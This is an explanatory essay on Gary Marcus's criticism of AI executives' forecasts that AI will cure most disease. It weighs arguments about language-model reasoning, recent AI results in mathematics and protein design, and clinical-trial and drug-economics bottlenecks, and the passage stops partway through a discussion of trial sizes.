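# Gary Marcus on the promise that AI will cure all disease

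## What did the AI leaders promise, and what has Marcus said about it?

Since 2024, the heads of several leading artificial intelligence companies have forecast that AI will cure or end most disease, in some versions within about ten years. The best known forecasts come from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Demis Hassabis, who ran Google's AI division, Google DeepMind, until August 2026. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has made a similar but looser promise. The American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejects these timelines. He hopes AI will eventually help to beat cancer, but he thinks doing so will require a different kind of AI, changes in how companies develop drugs, and much more time.

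Marcus is an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University. According to his Project Syndicate author page, he founded two AI companies, Robust.AI and Geometric.AI. His books include *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) and *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024). He became widely known in 2023, when he sat beside Altman at a US Senate hearing and both men urged politicians to consider regulating AI. Two years later, AFP still described him as generative AI's great sceptic.

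His scepticism is mainly about large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini. An LLM learns to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text, and through that training it becomes able to answer questions, write programs and carry out tasks on a computer. Marcus has long held that this method produces systems that reason unreliably and make things up.

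AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that made Hassabis famous outside computing, is specialised to predict the shapes of proteins. Proteins are chains of small molecules that fold, and their shape largely determines what they do in the body and which drugs can bind to them. Mapping a single protein in the laboratory could take years. AlphaFold predicted the structures of 200 million in one year, according to CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*, and more than 3 million researchers were using it by February 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for the work. Marcus was delighted, and in *Two Nobel Prizes for AI, and Two Paths Forward* he described it as the first Nobel for neurosymbolic AI, the approach he has spent years recommending, which combines neural networks with explicit rules, symbols or search.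 So he doesn't object to using AI in biology, though he disputes the promises of cures.

The promises fall into three kinds. Some are hopes with no date, such as Amodei's remark at Davos in January 2026, in a conversation published by the World Economic Forum, that AI "will help us cure cancer". Nobody can ever show such a hope to be wrong. Other promises give a number of years, but the count begins only when some much more capable AI arrives, so they can't fail before then. The third kind is a forecast counted from today, which is the riskiest to make because, if it is wrong, it fails on a known date. Commentators often conflate the three, and Amodei and Marcus have both done so at times.

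### Amodei's conditional forecast

The most detailed promise, which Amodei made in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024, depends on the arrival of what he called "powerful AI". This would be a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work alone on tasks lasting days or weeks and to direct people and laboratory equipment through a computer. It would run as millions of copies, each working perhaps 10 to 100 times faster than a human. Amodei thought it could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer, and he set the question of timing aside. He guessed that once such AI exists, biology and medicine would make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, even allowing for slow experiments and clinical trials.

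He was quite uneven about what that progress would deliver:

- For cancer he expected the elimination of most cases. Cuts of 95% or more in both deaths and new cases seemed possible to him, though some rare and difficult tumours might persist.
- For Alzheimer's disease he expected prevention, and warned that existing damage might be very hard to reverse.
- Heart disease went into a catch-all category with diabetes and obesity, under the heading of improved treatment.
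- Most mental illness could "probably be cured", he thought, with conditions that involve the physical structure of the brain harder to treat.
- The human lifespan would double, to about 150 years.

Amodei added that he had not used a rigorous method to make the list and that its details would almost certainly be wrong. On what he called an aggressive timeline, everything on it would come true 7 to 12 years after the essay, between late 2031 and late 2036.

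Marcus went for the premise. In a 2025 post, Marcus, in *Nobel Prizes and The AI Hype Hall of Fame*, called the idea of AI matching Nobel laureates by 2026 or 2027 "absurd beyond words". He set it beside two older predictions: the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's claim in 2016 that AI would outdo radiologists within five years, and Elon Musk's in 2019 that a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in little more than a year. Marcus did accept that the AI of 2026 or 2027 would be valuable to future laureates. What he doubted was that it would, in the next few years, conceive and carry out Nobel-calibre work by itself. He had already bet on this. In the terms that Marcus and Brundage (2024) published, one of the feats that Marcus bet against AI managing was to make "paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries" with little or no human involvement. (Miles Brundage, who took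 the other side, is an AI policy researcher who had just left OpenAI.)

In the 2025 post, though, Marcus wrote that Amodei had "promised" such AI as early as 2026. Amodei had written that it could come then, or much later. The complaint fits Amodei's co-founder Jack Clark better, since Marcus also quotes him as saying flatly that such systems "will be built" in late 2026 or early 2027. In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei still put powerful AI one to two years away at the earliest, and possibly much later.

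### The doubled lifespan

On 23 January 2025, on a panel at Davos, Amodei put a timeframe on the lifespan item from his list. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans* (2025), he reasoned that if AI can compress a century of biology into five to ten years, and humans without AI would need about a century to double the average lifespan, then the doubling might come in five to ten years. He called this "not at all crazy" but qualified it with "if we really get this AI stuff right". He also cautioned that "this is not a very exact science", according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Hilariously Claims AI Will Double Human Lifespans Within a Decade*.

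The arithmetic is fine, but the conclusion depends mostly on the second supposition, which has little evidence behind it. In the 2024 essay Amodei supported it with a trend: life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 during the twentieth century, so another doubling would continue the pattern. He conceded in the same passage that the earlier gains came mostly from preventing deaths in childhood, and that slowing ageing would take quite different treatments. That removes much of the reason for extending the trend. His other evidence was that some existing drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%, and that some turtles live for 200 years. Also, within ten years nobody could observe people living to 150. At best, doctors would have treatments that they expected to have that effect. Amodei acknowledges this difficulty in the essay, where he calls for reliable biological markers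 of ageing so that researchers needn't wait decades for a result.

Marcus attacked this promise in *F Cancer*, a Substack essay of March 2026 that is his fullest statement on AI and disease. Marcus, who had lost both parents, an aunt and several close friends to cancer, was responding to an essay by Emilia Javorsky, a physician scientist at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI. He called Amodei's claims about doubling lifespan in the next decade "ridiculous" and "deluded", and offered them as an example of technosolutionism, the belief that the right technology alone can solve a problem with biological, economic and social causes.

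Marcus's attack is clear but takes up only one sentence, in brackets. The rest of his essay is about cancer and the drug business, with nothing specific on ageing. He also left out Amodei's condition about powerful AI. That would be unfair to Amodei's 2024 essay, but it's a reasonable reading of his Davos remarks, because on stage he had reduced the condition to little more than AI being able to speed things up.

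### Hassabis, from "the next decade or so" to "one day"

Hassabis made his best-known statement in April 2025 on the CBS television programme *60 Minutes*. According to Fanatical Futurist (2025), he said that designing a single drug takes ten years and billions of dollars on average, and that AI might cut the time to months or even weeks. He then expressed the hope that "one day maybe we can cure all diseases with the help of AI". He gave a timeframe only when the interviewer pressed him on whether AI could end disease altogether, replying that this was within reach, "maybe within the next decade or so".

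Hassabis qualified this forecast with a "maybe", and its decade began on the day he spoke. It fits poorly with other things he told the same programme. He said artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human abilities in all areas, was five to ten years away, and that present systems could not yet come up with a new hypothesis. If AGI took the full ten years, almost none of the decade would remain for it to cure anything. The forecast makes more sense if Hassabis expected most of the progress to come from specialised tools like AlphaFold. Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that grew out of DeepMind, works on such tools.

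Hassabis has been vaguer about timing in 2026, and none of the statements quoted here gives a deadline. In February he told Fortune that moving drug discovery from the laboratory to computer simulation could make it "1,000 times more efficient". At Google's developer conference in May, he said the company wanted to rethink drug discovery "with the goal of one day solving all disease", as Victoria Song of The Verge reported. That month, in Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, he described Isomorphic's aim as technology that cures "hundreds of diseases", a narrower aim than curing all disease. In August he stepped down as chief executive to become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, with more time for Isomorphic, as Fortune (2026) reported. *Cure all disease* (Reece, 2026) quotes his message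 to staff on that occasion, which said he wanted AI to "help finally cure diseases like cancer".

Marcus appears never to have answered Hassabis's ten-year forecast. He may have mentioned it in passing on X, but he has no known post or interview on the subject, and "F Cancer" doesn't mention Hassabis. His writing about Hassabis is mostly friendly. In the post on the Nobel prizes, he praised Hassabis for his open-mindedness and for seeing that AI needed a new approach, and on X he has cited Hassabis against the view that AGI is near. The objections in "F Cancer" would apply to a promise to end all disease by about 2035 at least as well as to anything Amodei wrote in 2024, but that is an inference Marcus doesn't seem to have drawn in public.

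### Altman's ten gigawatts

In September 2025, Altman wrote that with ten gigawatts of computing power, roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors, AI might be able to work out how to cure cancer. His sentence includes a "maybe" and no date, so it belongs with the undated hopes. It also gives no reason why the figure should be ten gigawatts rather than one or a hundred.

The closest Marcus came to answering Altman's claim about cancer was a comment reported three months before Altman made it. In June 2025, Altman published "The Gentle Singularity", an essay on how AI would transform the world. Futurism's *Gary's Jawed* reported Marcus's reaction: Altman "keeps doubling down on bigger and bigger promises that are harder to keep". Marcus compared him to Elizabeth Holmes, whose company Theranos claimed to run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood, and who went to prison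 for defrauding its investors. The comparison was about Altman's promises in general.

### "Less than a decade"

In November 2026 Amodei dropped the condition. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and on 10 November it released a video for investors. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him in it naming cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness, and saying that "these will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". The phrase "if we do this right" came in his next sentence, about an "age of miracles". He and his six co-founders were much more careful in the letter to investors they signed for the same share sale. It describes AI "potentially curing" a similar list of diseases, and the passage sets no date.

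EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) pointed out that the 2024 essay had made the timeline depend on powerful AI and had set a different goal for each of the four diseases. The deadline has hardly moved. Less than a decade from November 2026 means before late 2036, which is when the aggressive timeline of 2024 also ended. Amodei may believe that powerful AI is now close enough that the condition hardly matters. But the goals have become more ambitious. The goal for heart disease was better treatment and is now to make it a relic of the past, and the reservations about stubborn tumours and irreversible brain damage are gone.

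Marcus (2026) replied two days later in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*, and this time he was attacking a claim Amodei had actually made. He wrote that it would not happen on anything like that timeline. Cancer "is more than one thing", he argued, and eradicating it will take more than a decade. He called curing mental illness that quickly "absolute fantasy". He also brought up Elizabeth Holmes again, now in reference to Amodei, whose promises he thought would have made her blush.

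But most of the post is other people's writing. Marcus collected reactions on X from doctors, cancer researchers and drug company executives, including David Ricks, the chief executive of Eli Lilly, who called the forecast unlikely. Marcus endorses two practical objections he took from them: that biology lacks the necessary data, and that nobody can speed up clinical trials enough. He barely raised the objection he himself has pressed for years, which concerns what language models can and can't do.

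## Why does Marcus think today's language models cannot deliver cures?

Marcus has never set this objection out as a formal argument. The steps are scattered over several posts, most of them in his early 2025 post on the "AI Hype Hall of Fame", and they run roughly like this:

1. Curing the major diseases will take science of the highest standard, the kind that wins Nobel prizes.
2. Such science needs sound logic, reliable causal reasoning and originality.
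3. Current AI has no firm grasp of any of these.
4. The gap won't close soon, because the last 20% of a problem is often very hard even when the first 80% came easily.
5. So for the next few years AI will help scientists without replacing them, and it won't deliver cures on the promised timetable.

Marcus says that Nobel-calibre science needs those three abilities and that AI lacks them. He also assumes, without saying so, that cures require science of that calibre, and this is the easiest step to doubt. Many useful drugs have come from competent, laborious work that would never win a prize. If AI made it possible to do a thousand times as much of that work, some cures might follow. The assumption is fair enough as a reply to Amodei, though, because he made Nobel-level AI the condition of his 2024 forecast.

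### Good near the training data, poor away from it

Marcus's reason for doubting LLMs predates them. In 1998 he reported training small neural networks on the very simple task of repeating back whatever number they received, using only even numbers written in binary. As he told Hoffmann in *‘Not on the Best Path’*, the networks handled some new even numbers but failed systematically on odd ones. In binary every even number ends in 0, so the training examples never had a 1 in the last place. Marcus concluded that neural networks are good at interpolation, or filling the gaps between examples, and bad at extrapolation to cases of a new sort. He thinks today's far larger networks have the same weakness.

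In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, Marcus (2024) compared an LLM to a times table that stops at 12 × 12 and so is no help with 13 × 14. He accepted that LLMs generalise a little, but thought their deepest problem was perhaps that they cannot check their own work. In one of his examples, ChatGPT answered a reworked riddle by naming a man's mother, although she was already dead in this version.

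If this is right, it's a serious problem for medicine. An undiscovered cure is likely to be fairly far from anything in the training data, and a system that can't tell its good ideas from its bad ones would overwhelm researchers with plausible candidates.

Marcus's evidence that the last 20% takes so long is mostly the failed forecasts by Musk and Hinton, most prominently Hinton's about radiologists. Nine years after that forecast, Marcus knew of no radiologist whom AI had replaced, and AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) also lists it as missed. Radiology had plenty of AI tools in the meantime. DeepTech's *AI治病，走到哪一步了？* (2026) cites a study in the medical journal JAMA that found 723 of the 950 AI medical devices with US authorisation were for radiology.

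The comparison with radiology is weaker than it looks. Hinton predicted that AI would outperform radiologists, and Marcus answers that radiologists still have jobs, but both could be true. The difference matters a great deal for disease, because a cure found by AI would help patients just as much if every human biologist kept their job.

### The language of biology

In "F Cancer", Marcus adds a reason specific to medicine. He quotes David Ricks of Eli Lilly as saying that LLMs aren't particularly good at biology and chemistry questions because they were trained "on the human language, not on the language of chemistry, physics, and biology".

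Ricks said this on a podcast while arguing for many narrow models, each built to predict one kind of thing in biology, according to *Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI* (Angelo, 2026). Lilly uses AlphaFold, but Ricks guessed that predicting a protein's structure is about a thousandth of the problems in drug discovery. He also compared humans to "a toddler in the language of biology". That remark applies to more than LLMs, because if people barely know the language, no AI of any design can simply learn it from them.

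Marcus mostly endorses Javorsky's essay, but he uses the Ricks quotation to argue that she plays down how important the right algorithm is and how far away it is. He writes that beating cancer will take both reforms to drug development and "deeper forms of artificial intelligence" that reason better about chemistry, physics and biology. He is closer to Amodei than his tone suggests, since both think much better AI would do a lot against cancer. They disagree about whether anyone is close to building it.

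He hardly argues the point against Javorsky, though. Besides Ricks, he offers only that drugs that work in animals often fail in people because we don't understand biology well enough, and he adds that this problem isn't specific to AI. That seems to support her position at least as well as his.

### AlphaFold as the counter-model

Marcus would instead build neurosymbolic AI, in which a neural network makes quick guesses based on familiar examples, and a symbolic part works out what follows from them and rejects what fails. In his 2024 post, he gave two Google DeepMind systems as examples. In AlphaGeometry, a language model suggests ideas for a geometry proof and a rule-based engine makes the deductions. In AlphaProof, a language model feeds a search through proofs written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Together they reached silver-medal standard at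 the International Mathematical Olympiad, although people first had to translate the questions into formal notation, which Marcus called a kind of cheat.

Marcus's example from biology is AlphaFold, which he ranks as one of AI's two biggest contributions to date. He likes that its second version places a custom-built network inside classical machinery that searches for and combines information, rather than relying on one massive network to get from a protein's sequence to its shape. Calling it "neurosymbolic" is a bit generous, because the classical parts mainly find related proteins in databases and prepare the results, while the neural network does most of the shape prediction. Still, the broader point about specialised systems holds up well. In August 2026 Moderna and Merck announced that a personalised cancer vaccine had met its main goal in a phase 3 trial against melanoma, and the vaccine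 is designed partly with machine learning, as DeepTech reports.

Marcus's argument damages Amodei's forecast much more than Hassabis's. Hassabis's hopes for medicine rest largely on AlphaFold and its successors, which are the sort of AI Marcus recommends. Hassabis also has similar doubts about current systems. At Davos in January 2026, he said they were "nowhere near" AGI, according to Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*. He thought one or two more breakthroughs might be necessary, and the gaps he listed included learning from a few examples, learning continuously, long-term memory, and reasoning and planning. AI would also have to come up with its own breakthrough conjectures, which he called much harder than tackling existing ones. Amodei said at the same meeting that AI would be doing "Nobel-level" research in several fields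 within two years.

Ricks's point is a bigger problem for Hassabis. If protein structure is only a thousandth of the problem, AlphaFold's successors have an enormous amount left to solve in a decade.

### The tests that models kept passing

In February 2025 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, reviewed Marcus's past criticisms of LLMs. In January 2020 Marcus published easy problems that OpenAI's GPT-2 got wrong, and took them as a sign that it was time to consider other approaches. GPT-3 solved most of them. Marcus then listed 15 problems that GPT-3 got wrong, and GPT-4 solved most of those. In early 2025 he found that ChatGPT had left states out of a table of US states. Todd pointed out that Marcus had used the free version, and that o1, a paid model that works through a problem before answering, made none of the mistakes Marcus had found.

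Marcus doesn't seem to have published a full reply, although he and Todd discussed it on X and, by Todd's account, smoothed things over. But he had given a partial answer in his 2024 post. He wrote that whenever someone posts a failure, other people try variations and some systems get some of them right, but it is always possible to find a new variation that a given system gets wrong. That is a decent defence of the claim that LLMs were unreliable, but it doesn't support his forecasts. Marcus repeatedly treated current failures as evidence that the approach was reaching its limits, and wrote in the same post that it had "reached a plateau". The models that followed were still basically LLMs, with a lot of extra training by trial and error, and they kept improving.

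### What AI proved in 2026

By the end of 2026 there was much better evidence than riddles. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's models had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859 and probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean code, and *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the Lean community has verified it.

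In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in six months. In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in physics, and it got 49 right.

So the claim that current AI lacks sound logic is out of date. The physics result counts especially against Marcus, because physics has no equivalent of Lean to catch mistakes along the way.

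Originality is harder to judge. Earlier in 2026, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argued in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that AI's proofs of open problems mostly recombined existing techniques, and that some of those problems had stayed open because few people had looked at them. Many people had worked on the Riemann hypothesis. Two days after its proof was announced, Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing", but stressed that Alpöge had guided the work for months and that, as far as Marcus had heard, the proof introduced no new techniques or concepts. A week later, Neuroskeptic (2026), in *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science*, reported that experts were calling the proof brilliantly creative because it used ideas from across mathematics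 in unexpected ways, and that other AI agents were by then producing serious proofs with no human input. It is getting hard to deny that AI has some originality, at least in mathematics.

Another complaint is that the AI proofs bring no understanding. For this reason, *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, by De Toffoli and Duede, rejects them as proofs in the full sense. Medicine does not always need such understanding. Doctors have prescribed many drugs for years before anyone knew how they worked.

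Proving theorems doesn't show whether a language model can reason about causes, because a mathematical proof contains no causes and effects. Biologists constantly depend on causal reasoning, for instance to work out whether a protein drives a disease or merely appears alongside it. This part of Marcus's argument is therefore about as strong as it was in 2025.

Epoch AI, a research group that tests models on its own staff's work, also offers Marcus some support. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six recent models met the group's standard for employees on any task. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. That looks like a lack of originality, or at least of judgement. But Epoch's work isn't biology, and the gap may be closing quickly. In October,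 Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported a best average score of 65% in an earlier round, in *We tried to automate Epoch*. By November the best was about 82%. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, who had early access to Anthropic's newest model, thinks its weaknesses are no longer simple errors or hallucinations, the faults Marcus has complained about most.

### The bet with Brundage

Marcus has a bet with Brundage, still open, that covers whether AI can make Nobel-calibre discoveries. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists this among ten tasks, and Brundage wins if a panel of judges finds that AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. Marcus will pay $2,000 to charity if he loses, and Brundage will pay $20,000 if he does. The suggested budget for each task is about a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort.

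The Riemann proof probably doesn't qualify as the discovery, because AI has to make the discovery almost alone and Alpöge worked on the proof with Claude for months. The judges might also hesitate to count a theorem as a scientific discovery. In Scientific American, Bengt Nordén, a former chair of the Nobel Committee for Chemistry, says that a Nobel discovery must be useful, have a rich impact and open a door to further understanding. AI agents have since produced proofs alone, which come closer to meeting the autonomy requirement. Brundage can miss two tasks and still win, so he doesn't need a discovery. In January 2025, forecasters answering Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance, but that figure is too old to be much of a guide now.

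### Why biology is harder to check

Marcus's best reply to the Riemann proof is that Alpöge and Claude could check their steps in Lean. An AI can try a step there and find out whether it is valid, with practically no risk that a false one is accepted. Because it can build on each valid step, even a system that is usually wrong can make a lot of progress with enough attempts. Marcus points out that Claude could also draw on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that hundreds of people or more had written over several years. He says he predicted in 2024 that methods relying on this kind of checking would help mathematics more than other fields.

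Biology has nothing like Lean. Someone has to run an experiment to check a guess about which protein to block, and the experiment may take weeks and may give the wrong answer. Researchers can't safely build on a thousand such results in a row. Neuroskeptic adds that a missing proof almost never holds biology back.

Mowshowitz quotes a comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Yudkowsky expects the methods to carry over to "anything you can definitely test". People can eventually test whether a drug works, so the disagreement is over how quick, cheap and reliable a test has to be before AI can make this sort of progress.

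The most useful evidence on that comes from Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026). Anthropic asked Claude to design small proteins that latch onto 15 target proteins, which is how many medicines work. After a long initial prompt, Claude ran the project with almost no human help. It chose where on each target to attach, generated designs with specialist protein models, and used more of these models to pick the most promising. Two outside companies made and tested 1,320 designs. Of these, 354 bound to their targets, and Claude succeeded against 14 of the 15 targets. All 90 designs for the remaining target, a bacterial protein with a smooth surface, failed. Depending on the setup, 22% to 35% of designs worked, compared with a typical rate of 10% to 15%.

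Wilke (2026), in *Has Anthropic solved the peptide-binder design problem?*, was unimpressed by the science because Claude used existing tools and followed 16,000 words of instructions from someone who knew protein design well. He suspected that newer tools, published results on the same targets, or luck might explain the high success rate. Anthropic says it included two new targets to guard against copying. But Wilke is surely right that Claude discovered nothing about how to design proteins. It did skilled work fast, which is what Marcus said AI would do for scientists.

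The experiment supports the Ricks remark less well, because an LLM that learned mostly from human language was able to operate the narrow models that Ricks favours. Anthropic has also been working with chemists to improve Claude's grasp of their notations and instrument readings, as its *Making Claude a chemist* (2026) describes.

It also blurs the choice Marcus offers between LLMs and neurosymbolic AI. In 2024 he accepted that LLMs could serve as components in larger systems, and Claude working with Lean is arguably such a system. He can fairly claim some credit for that, but it weakens his case against Amodei, whose forecast was never about a language model working without tools.

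The specialist models in the protein experiment gave Claude a quick but fallible way to discard bad designs before laboratory testing, somewhat as Lean does for proofs in mathematics. These models could be trained because biologists had spent decades collecting protein structures. But as Anthropic acknowledges, tight binding is only the first step towards a drug. No model is nearly as good at predicting whether a molecule will be safe in the human body or help a patient, and for now the only way to find out is to test it in people.

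## Would a much better AI be enough to cure disease quickly?

Marcus's second argument would hold even if he were wrong about language models. In "F Cancer", he writes that "Even if we had perfect AI, it would only be part of the battle." Human bodies are so complicated, and differ so much from one another, that nobody can reliably predict what a drug will do in them. Companies also abandon some useful drugs because they wouldn't make money. Most of this comes from the essay he was responding to, Javorsky's *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (2026). She goes further than Marcus, arguing that a shortage of intelligence was never the main barrier to new cancer treatments, so even a superintelligent AI would leave the main barriers in place.

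Javorsky's evidence isn't very convincing. She points out that, by some estimates, medical knowledge took 50 years to double in the 1950s and only 73 days by 2020, while cancer deaths and yearly drug approvals hardly changed. But more findings don't amount to more intelligence, especially if up to 70% of biomedical findings fail to replicate, as she herself reports. Cancer deaths have also changed more than she suggests. Amodei notes in his 2024 essay that the death rate has fallen by about 2% a year for decades, which adds up to a third over 20 years.

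She is more persuasive when she says that there are already more scientists than laboratories can support. In Asterisk's *AI After Drug Development*, a machine-learning researcher at a biotech company similarly says that the field rarely lacks interesting ideas, but that testing each one is enormously expensive. An AI that mostly produced more ideas would just add to the number waiting to be tested.

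### Why drugs fail in people

Marcus suspects that many drugs fail in trials even though they work for some patients, because nobody understands biology well enough to predict which patients they will help. Javorsky gives the example of a drug that works remarkably well in 30% of patients. Regulators mostly judge a drug by its average effect, so this one may fail and never reach the people it would have cured.

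Marcus also writes that, according to "one analysis", 92% of drug trials that work with animals have toxicity problems in humans. The number is plausible, but "toxicity" is almost certainly the wrong word. Javorsky gives similar figures, 97% in the summary of her essay and over 90% in Center for Humane Technology's *Why superintelligence won't cure cancer*, an interview from April 2026. She counts treatments that cure mice and then fail in people for any reason, including that they don't work. Marcus's 92% may go back to a 2004 estimate by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a compound entering human trials had an 8% chance of reaching the market. The FDA's estimate also counts every kind of failure.

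Historically, about half of all drugs have passed phase 1, which mainly tests safety, according to a Boston Consulting Group (BCG) analysis that Santoro (2026) cites. That pass rate would be very unlikely if 92% of the drugs were too toxic to use.

The correction strengthens Marcus's argument. AI is getting good at predicting toxicity, as Javorsky says in the interview, because chemists have large libraries of compounds whose side effects they already know. Predicting whether a drug will work is much harder. Santoro distinguishes between a bad molecule and a bad biological bet, where the molecule blocks its target protein but this doesn't change the disease. He thinks AI has largely solved the first problem but made little progress on the second.

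The obvious remedy is more data, and drug companies have plenty. But the medicinal chemist Derek Lowe, quoted in Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*, says that researchers don't know how to clean up and categorise their "piles and piles of data", or even whether it can be done. Lowe's objection, which Marcus doesn't make in "F Cancer", suggests that the record of past experiments won't do for cancer what decades of carefully collected protein structures did for AlphaFold. Somebody will have to make new measurements, many of them in living people. Javorsky's model for this is the UK Biobank, which has followed 500,000 volunteers for some 20 years.

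### Drugs that don't pay

Marcus takes his main economic example, antibiotics, from Javorsky. Doctors hold a new antibiotic in reserve to keep bacteria from becoming resistant to it, so a good one may sell very little. Six startups won FDA approval for new antibiotics between 2017 and 2023, and by 2023 all of them had gone bankrupt, sold themselves or started shutting down, according to *The broken market for antibiotics* (2023). About 80% of their 300 scientists had left the field. Javorsky also cites halicin, an antibiotic researchers found with the help of AI. Patients still can't get it six years later, and she blames the economics.

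This counts against Amodei's claim that medicines generally reach patients once developed. He does expect drug-resistant bacteria to be especially hard to defeat, but the reason he gives is that they evolve quickly.

The other example is tanespimycin, a cancer drug. Marcus says its developer dropped a drug "that actually works" because it was hard to make and its patent was running out. The evidence for both claims is thin. Bristol-Myers Squibb stopped developing the drug in 2010, during late-stage trials against multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and there is no definitive explanation of why, according to Surf Wiki's *Tanespimycin*. The company abandoned the trials that would have settled whether the drug worked, so nobody can say with confidence that it did.

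The economic argument does little to weaken the promises about cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness. These diseases have huge numbers of patients, and a drug that cured Alzheimer's would easily find buyers. Javorsky replies that the market rewards long treatment better than cures, so companies charge over a million dollars for a one-off gene therapy to match the revenue they would have earned over a patient's lifetime. That is a reason to expect cures to be expensive, and perhaps out of many people's reach, but it doesn't show that companies won't develop them. The economics matter more for the promise to end *all* disease, which has to include rare conditions and resistant infections. Even there, Javorsky herself suggests that AI could cut the cost of trials enough to make some unprofitable drugs worth developing.

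### How much time would faster research save?

An example shows why trials matter so much. Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, with 5 years before human trials and 7 years of trials and review. These numbers are invented, but the total fits the 10 to 15 years that Santoro gives as typical.

| Scenario | Before human trials | Trials and review | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 5 years | 7 years | 12 years | none |
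| Early work ten times faster | 0.5 years | 7 years | 7.5 years | 1.6 times |
| Early work takes no time | 0 years | 7 years | 7 years | 1.7 times |
| Early work ten times faster, trials and review in one year | 0.5 years | 1 year | 1.5 years | 8 times |

Making the early work ten times faster makes the whole process only 1.6 times faster, and making it instant would barely improve on that. AI already saves some of this time. Insilico Medicine, which uses AI to find drugs, reports going from choosing a target to having a candidate ready for safety tests in about 18 months. Santoro puts the traditional time at four to six years.

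AI could also pick better candidates. If the share that succeed rose from 10% to 20%, a company would need five candidates for each approval instead of ten. That would save a lot of money but wouldn't shorten any trial. Patients would get a drug sooner only where companies would otherwise have tried one candidate after another.

Amodei's latest deadline for four major diseases falls before late 2036. If a drug takes 7.5 years, work on it would have to begin by about spring 2029 and succeed at the first attempt. If a drug took only 1.5 years, there would be time for several attempts. So his forecast depends heavily on how much trials can be shortened.

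In a footnote, Marcus accepts that AI could soon help medical research by streamlining everyday tasks, recruiting trial subjects and handling paperwork. He expects its greatest near-term contribution to come from giving researchers better tools, which he contrasts with the "more dramatic magic" that some people hope for. This concession may be bigger than he realises, because if most of the delay is in the trials, routine help with recruitment might save more time than quickly designing a brilliant new molecule.

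### Amodei's answer

Amodei anticipated most of these objections. In his 2024 essay, he says that cells and animals "run at a fixed speed", that good biological data are scarce, and that a cancer cure may take some minimum time however intelligent the AI is. He is very sceptical that AI could deliver a century of progress in one year. He responds to the complaint about data by arguing that powerful AI would design experiments and invent new ways of measuring things, as well as analysing existing data.

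His case for ten times the normal rate starts from the claim that perhaps one major discovery a year accounts for over half of biology's progress. These are mostly new tools, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He thinks the supply of talent limits them, because the same few people often make several and many could have been made much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but nobody realised for another 25 years that it could edit genes in general. Many such discoveries don't depend on each other, so millions of AI researchers could pursue them at once.

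This is a good reply to the worked example, which follows one drug. A thousand drugs that each take 7.5 years could still transform medicine within a decade if companies started them all at once.

Finding enough patients for trials is a bigger problem for Amodei's argument than finding enough ideas. Javorsky points out that AI can produce a huge number of new molecules, but nobody can increase the number of people available to test them on.

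Amodei also argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends survival by a few months and has serious side effects, so companies need huge studies to show that it does more good than harm. He expects AI to produce drugs with much larger effects, and he expects better animal and cell models or simulations to weed out failures before trials. He cites the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which took nine months and in his view should have taken about two. He thinks that if each drug were delayed by roughly a year, a few rounds of trial and error would fit within 5 to 10 years.

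The statistics support him up to a point. For a simple trial comparing a drug with a placebo, a standard rule of thumb is that each group needs about 16/*d*² patients, where *d* is the drug's average benefit divided by the normal spread of results between patients. A weak drug with a *d* of 0.2 needs about 400 patients in each group, while a drug with twice the effect needs about 100.

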